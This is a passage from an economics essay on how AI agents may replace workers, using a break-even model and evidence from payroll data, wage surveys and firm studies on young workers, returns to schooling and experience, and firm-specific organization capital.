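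Redesign also costs money. Suppose the factory simplifies its product range so that 150 of the scheduler's 200 hard decisions become routine. The expected loss falls from $40,000 to $13,750, and the yearly saving rises to $46,250. If the redesign costs $150,000 beyond the setup cost, the payback time falls from 10 years to 7.6. A new factory has to design its processes anyway, so it would pay only the setup cost and recover it in 4.3 years.

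Chatterji and colleagues expect new firms to have an advantage of this kind. An established firm has to take skilled people off their current work to rebuild its processes, and rebuilding costs more when many processes depend on one another. If replacement happens mainly through new firms, its speed depends on how fast those firms win customers. If new firms took 3% of the older firms' remaining customers each year, the older firms would still have about half their original customers after 23 years. Chatterji and colleagues think very capable AI could make this competition much faster.

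### Young workers in exposed jobs

The break-even model implies that firms should first use agents in jobs that people learn quickly and that many of their workers hold. They should also start by using agents in place of new hires when workers quit. In a support job, the alternative to an agent is then a newcomer the firm would have to find and train. If the firm dismisses a trained worker instead, it loses someone who produces more than she earns. Firms can replace workers quickly without dismissals if many quit. If 20% of support workers quit each year, agents could take over about half the posts within three years. If 5% quit each year, as might happen in a job that takes years to learn, agents could take over only 14%.

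American payroll data show something like the start of this pattern. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used records from the payroll company ADP that cover 3.5 to 5 million employees a month, up to June 2026. They ranked occupations by how much of the work a language model could speed up. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by 10% in the other three. It was therefore

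1 − 0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 19%

lower than if it had kept pace. Experienced workers showed no such gap. The gap among young workers came from reduced hiring and not from more people leaving.

These figures fall far short of mass replacement. Total employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations still grew by about 4% over the period, compared with 6% for all occupations. ADP's chief economist, Richardson, reports in *Canaries Dashboard* that employment in July 2026 was 0.1% higher than a year before in highly exposed occupations and 1.1% higher in the least exposed.

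Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces codified knowledge, which recent graduates have, and complements tacit knowledge gained through practice. In a rough test, they found that entry-level employment grew more slowly in occupations that rely on formal education, and that employment of mid-career and senior workers grew faster in occupations that rely on experience. The first result lost statistical significance when they controlled for the share of graduates in each occupation, but the second did not. Their measure of tacit knowledge doesn't distinguish knowledge of a firm from knowledge of a trade.

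A decline that falls on newcomers can also have nothing to do with AI. Becker's theory predicts that firms will keep people with firm-specific skills in any slump and stop hiring. Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, checked this with government data on industries. They compared the change in young people's employment in exposed industries with the change in other industries, then subtracted the same comparison for older workers:

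(−0.143 − 0.082) − (0.023 − 0.069) ≈ −0.18

These are changes in logarithms, so employment of young workers in exposed industries fell about 16% relative to the rest. The same ranking of industries, applied to earlier downturns, gives −0.17 after the 2001 recession and −0.19 after that of 2008–09, long before generative AI. In those downturns, however, older workers in exposed industries lost jobs too, while recently their employment seems to have risen slightly, though that estimate is imprecise.

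Much of the decline also came too early for AI to explain easily. *The Trouble with Timing* (Iscenko and Millet, 2026) points out that almost half of it had happened by June 2023, seven months after ChatGPT appeared. Few firms could have reorganised their work around AI by then. However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that their estimate barely changed when they allowed for occupations' sensitivity to interest rates, the most common rival explanation. The gap among young workers also widened from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026, long after interest rates had peaked. AI could well explain more of the later decline than of the early one.

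Two other explanations are harder to dismiss. One is that graduates' job prospects worsened for reasons other than AI. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues allowed for the share of graduates in each occupation, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths fell from 18 percentage points to 9, though this could also mean that graduates' knowledge is exactly what AI replaces. The other is remote work. Emanuel and colleagues showed that engineers who sat near their teammates got more feedback, so firms whose staff work from home may hire fewer beginners because teaching them is harder. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that remote work made little difference to their results, but they cite a study by Lambert and Schindler, based on online profiles and job advertisements, which found that it accounted for much of the pattern.

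National surveys show a smaller decline. Between 2022 and 2024 the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13 points in the ADP data but only about 2 in the government's American Community Survey. Meng and Chen found a clear decline in another government survey, but it nearly vanished when they weighted each combination of occupation, state and month equally. Firm size may be one reason for the difference. In the break-even model, large firms can spread the setup cost over more identical posts, and they are overrepresented in the ADP data. Comparing large and small firms with the same kinds of jobs would test this.

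Studies of firms that adopted AI also have conflicting results. Meng and Chen cite American evidence that junior hiring slowed at adopting firms, Danish evidence of no such decline, and a study in which firms that adopted the coding assistant Copilot hired more entry-level software engineers.

### The pay of schooling and experience

If AI makes codified knowledge easy to get but leaves practical knowledge scarce, pay should shift toward practical knowledge. *Practice Makes Perfect* (Levy Yeyati, Judzik and Barbiero, 2026) tests this with a survey of American workers from 2018 to June 2026. It compares the quarter of occupations most exposed to AI with the quarter least exposed, using years of schooling as a proxy for codified knowledge and years since leaving school as a proxy for practical knowledge.

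Before ChatGPT, each extra year of schooling raised pay in the exposed occupations by about 7.5%. Afterwards this return fell by 0.55 percentage points relative to the comparison group. The value of another year of experience rose by 0.26 points for people three years into their careers, barely changed at fifteen years, and fell by 0.12 points at twenty-five. Levy Yeyati and colleagues suggest this is partly because practical judgement becomes more valuable when written knowledge is easy to get, and people gain that judgement fastest early in their careers. They also suggest that older workers have experience of methods that AI has made obsolete.

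The rise among younger workers may have another explanation. If firms hire fewer beginners, those who still get jobs may be unusually able, and their pay would rise faster even if experience were worth no more than before. The rise was also much weaker when Levy Yeyati and colleagues used a different measure of exposure to AI. The late-career result is even less certain, because pay for experience may already have been changing before ChatGPT was released.

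The estimated fall in the return to schooling depends on how researchers treat very high earnings, which the survey does not record exactly. Taking the recorded figures at face value shrinks the fall from 0.55 points to 0.09, but this method gives every top earner in a given month the same pay, which hides differences between them. Applying one cap to all years gives a fall of 0.53 points, which seems more reliable. However, Absawy's study of the same survey found that the return to education rose.

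None of this measures local knowledge directly, because years since leaving school include time at every employer. *AI is simultaneously aiding and replacing workers, wage data suggest*, Davis's analysis for the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, has the same limitation. It found that exposure to AI was associated with slower wage growth in occupations where experienced workers earn little more than beginners, and with slightly faster growth where they earn much more. Both studies suggest that practical knowledge keeps its value when AI arrives, but they would need to compare workers by tenure to show whether knowledge of one employer does too. Even then, pay reflects only part of what such knowledge is worth, as the tenure studies showed.

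### Firm-specific knowledge that AI helps to build

Other evidence supports the idea that firms must build up local knowledge before AI pays off. In *Canaries in the Gold Mine*, Babina, He and Jiang (2026) measured American public companies' AI investment by the share of their staff with AI skills. Firms that invested more became more productive in recent years, but not in the decade before. The researchers traced the gains to organization capital, which they define as durable firm-specific knowledge that comes from learning by doing.

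Firms whose share of AI workers grew one standard deviation faster than at other firms typically saw sales per worker grow by 6.2 percentage points more between 2018 and 2024, according to Long's (2026) summary in *Fact of the Week*. Judging by their descriptions, about 58% of AI jobs involved building organization capital, compared with 31% of other jobs. Babina explains in *Understanding Firms’ AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact* that the gains build up over several years. They are largest at firms that use AI to write down knowledge only they have or to redesign their processes, and at firms that started with little organization capital.

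If this is right, much of the setup cost in the break-even model is the pay of people who turn a firm's knowledge into something AI can use, and the work takes years. Firms would also have to hire before they could replace anyone.

However, the firms that hired AI specialists may already have been better managed, and so would have grown faster anyway. The researchers checked for earlier trends in productivity, but this can't rule out every other difference between these firms and the rest. Catching up may also explain why firms that started with little organization capital gained the most.

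Baslandze, McClure and colleagues draw a different conclusion from a survey of American executives. The typical firm in their survey added little capital when it adopted AI, which suggests it mostly rented knowledge from suppliers instead of building its own. Both findings could be true, since a large company with its own AI staff is not a typical firm. In a survey of the research, Babina also warns that studies can reach different conclusions because some measure what firms build and others measure what they buy.

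A firm that rents an agent can start quickly, but the agent comes with general knowledge, and the firm still has to teach it how the firm works. Building firm-specific knowledge usually takes years, and Chatterji and colleagues expect agents that can build it themselves to shorten that time. The productivity figures that Babina and colleagues studied end in 2024, too early to show whether agents have begun to do this.
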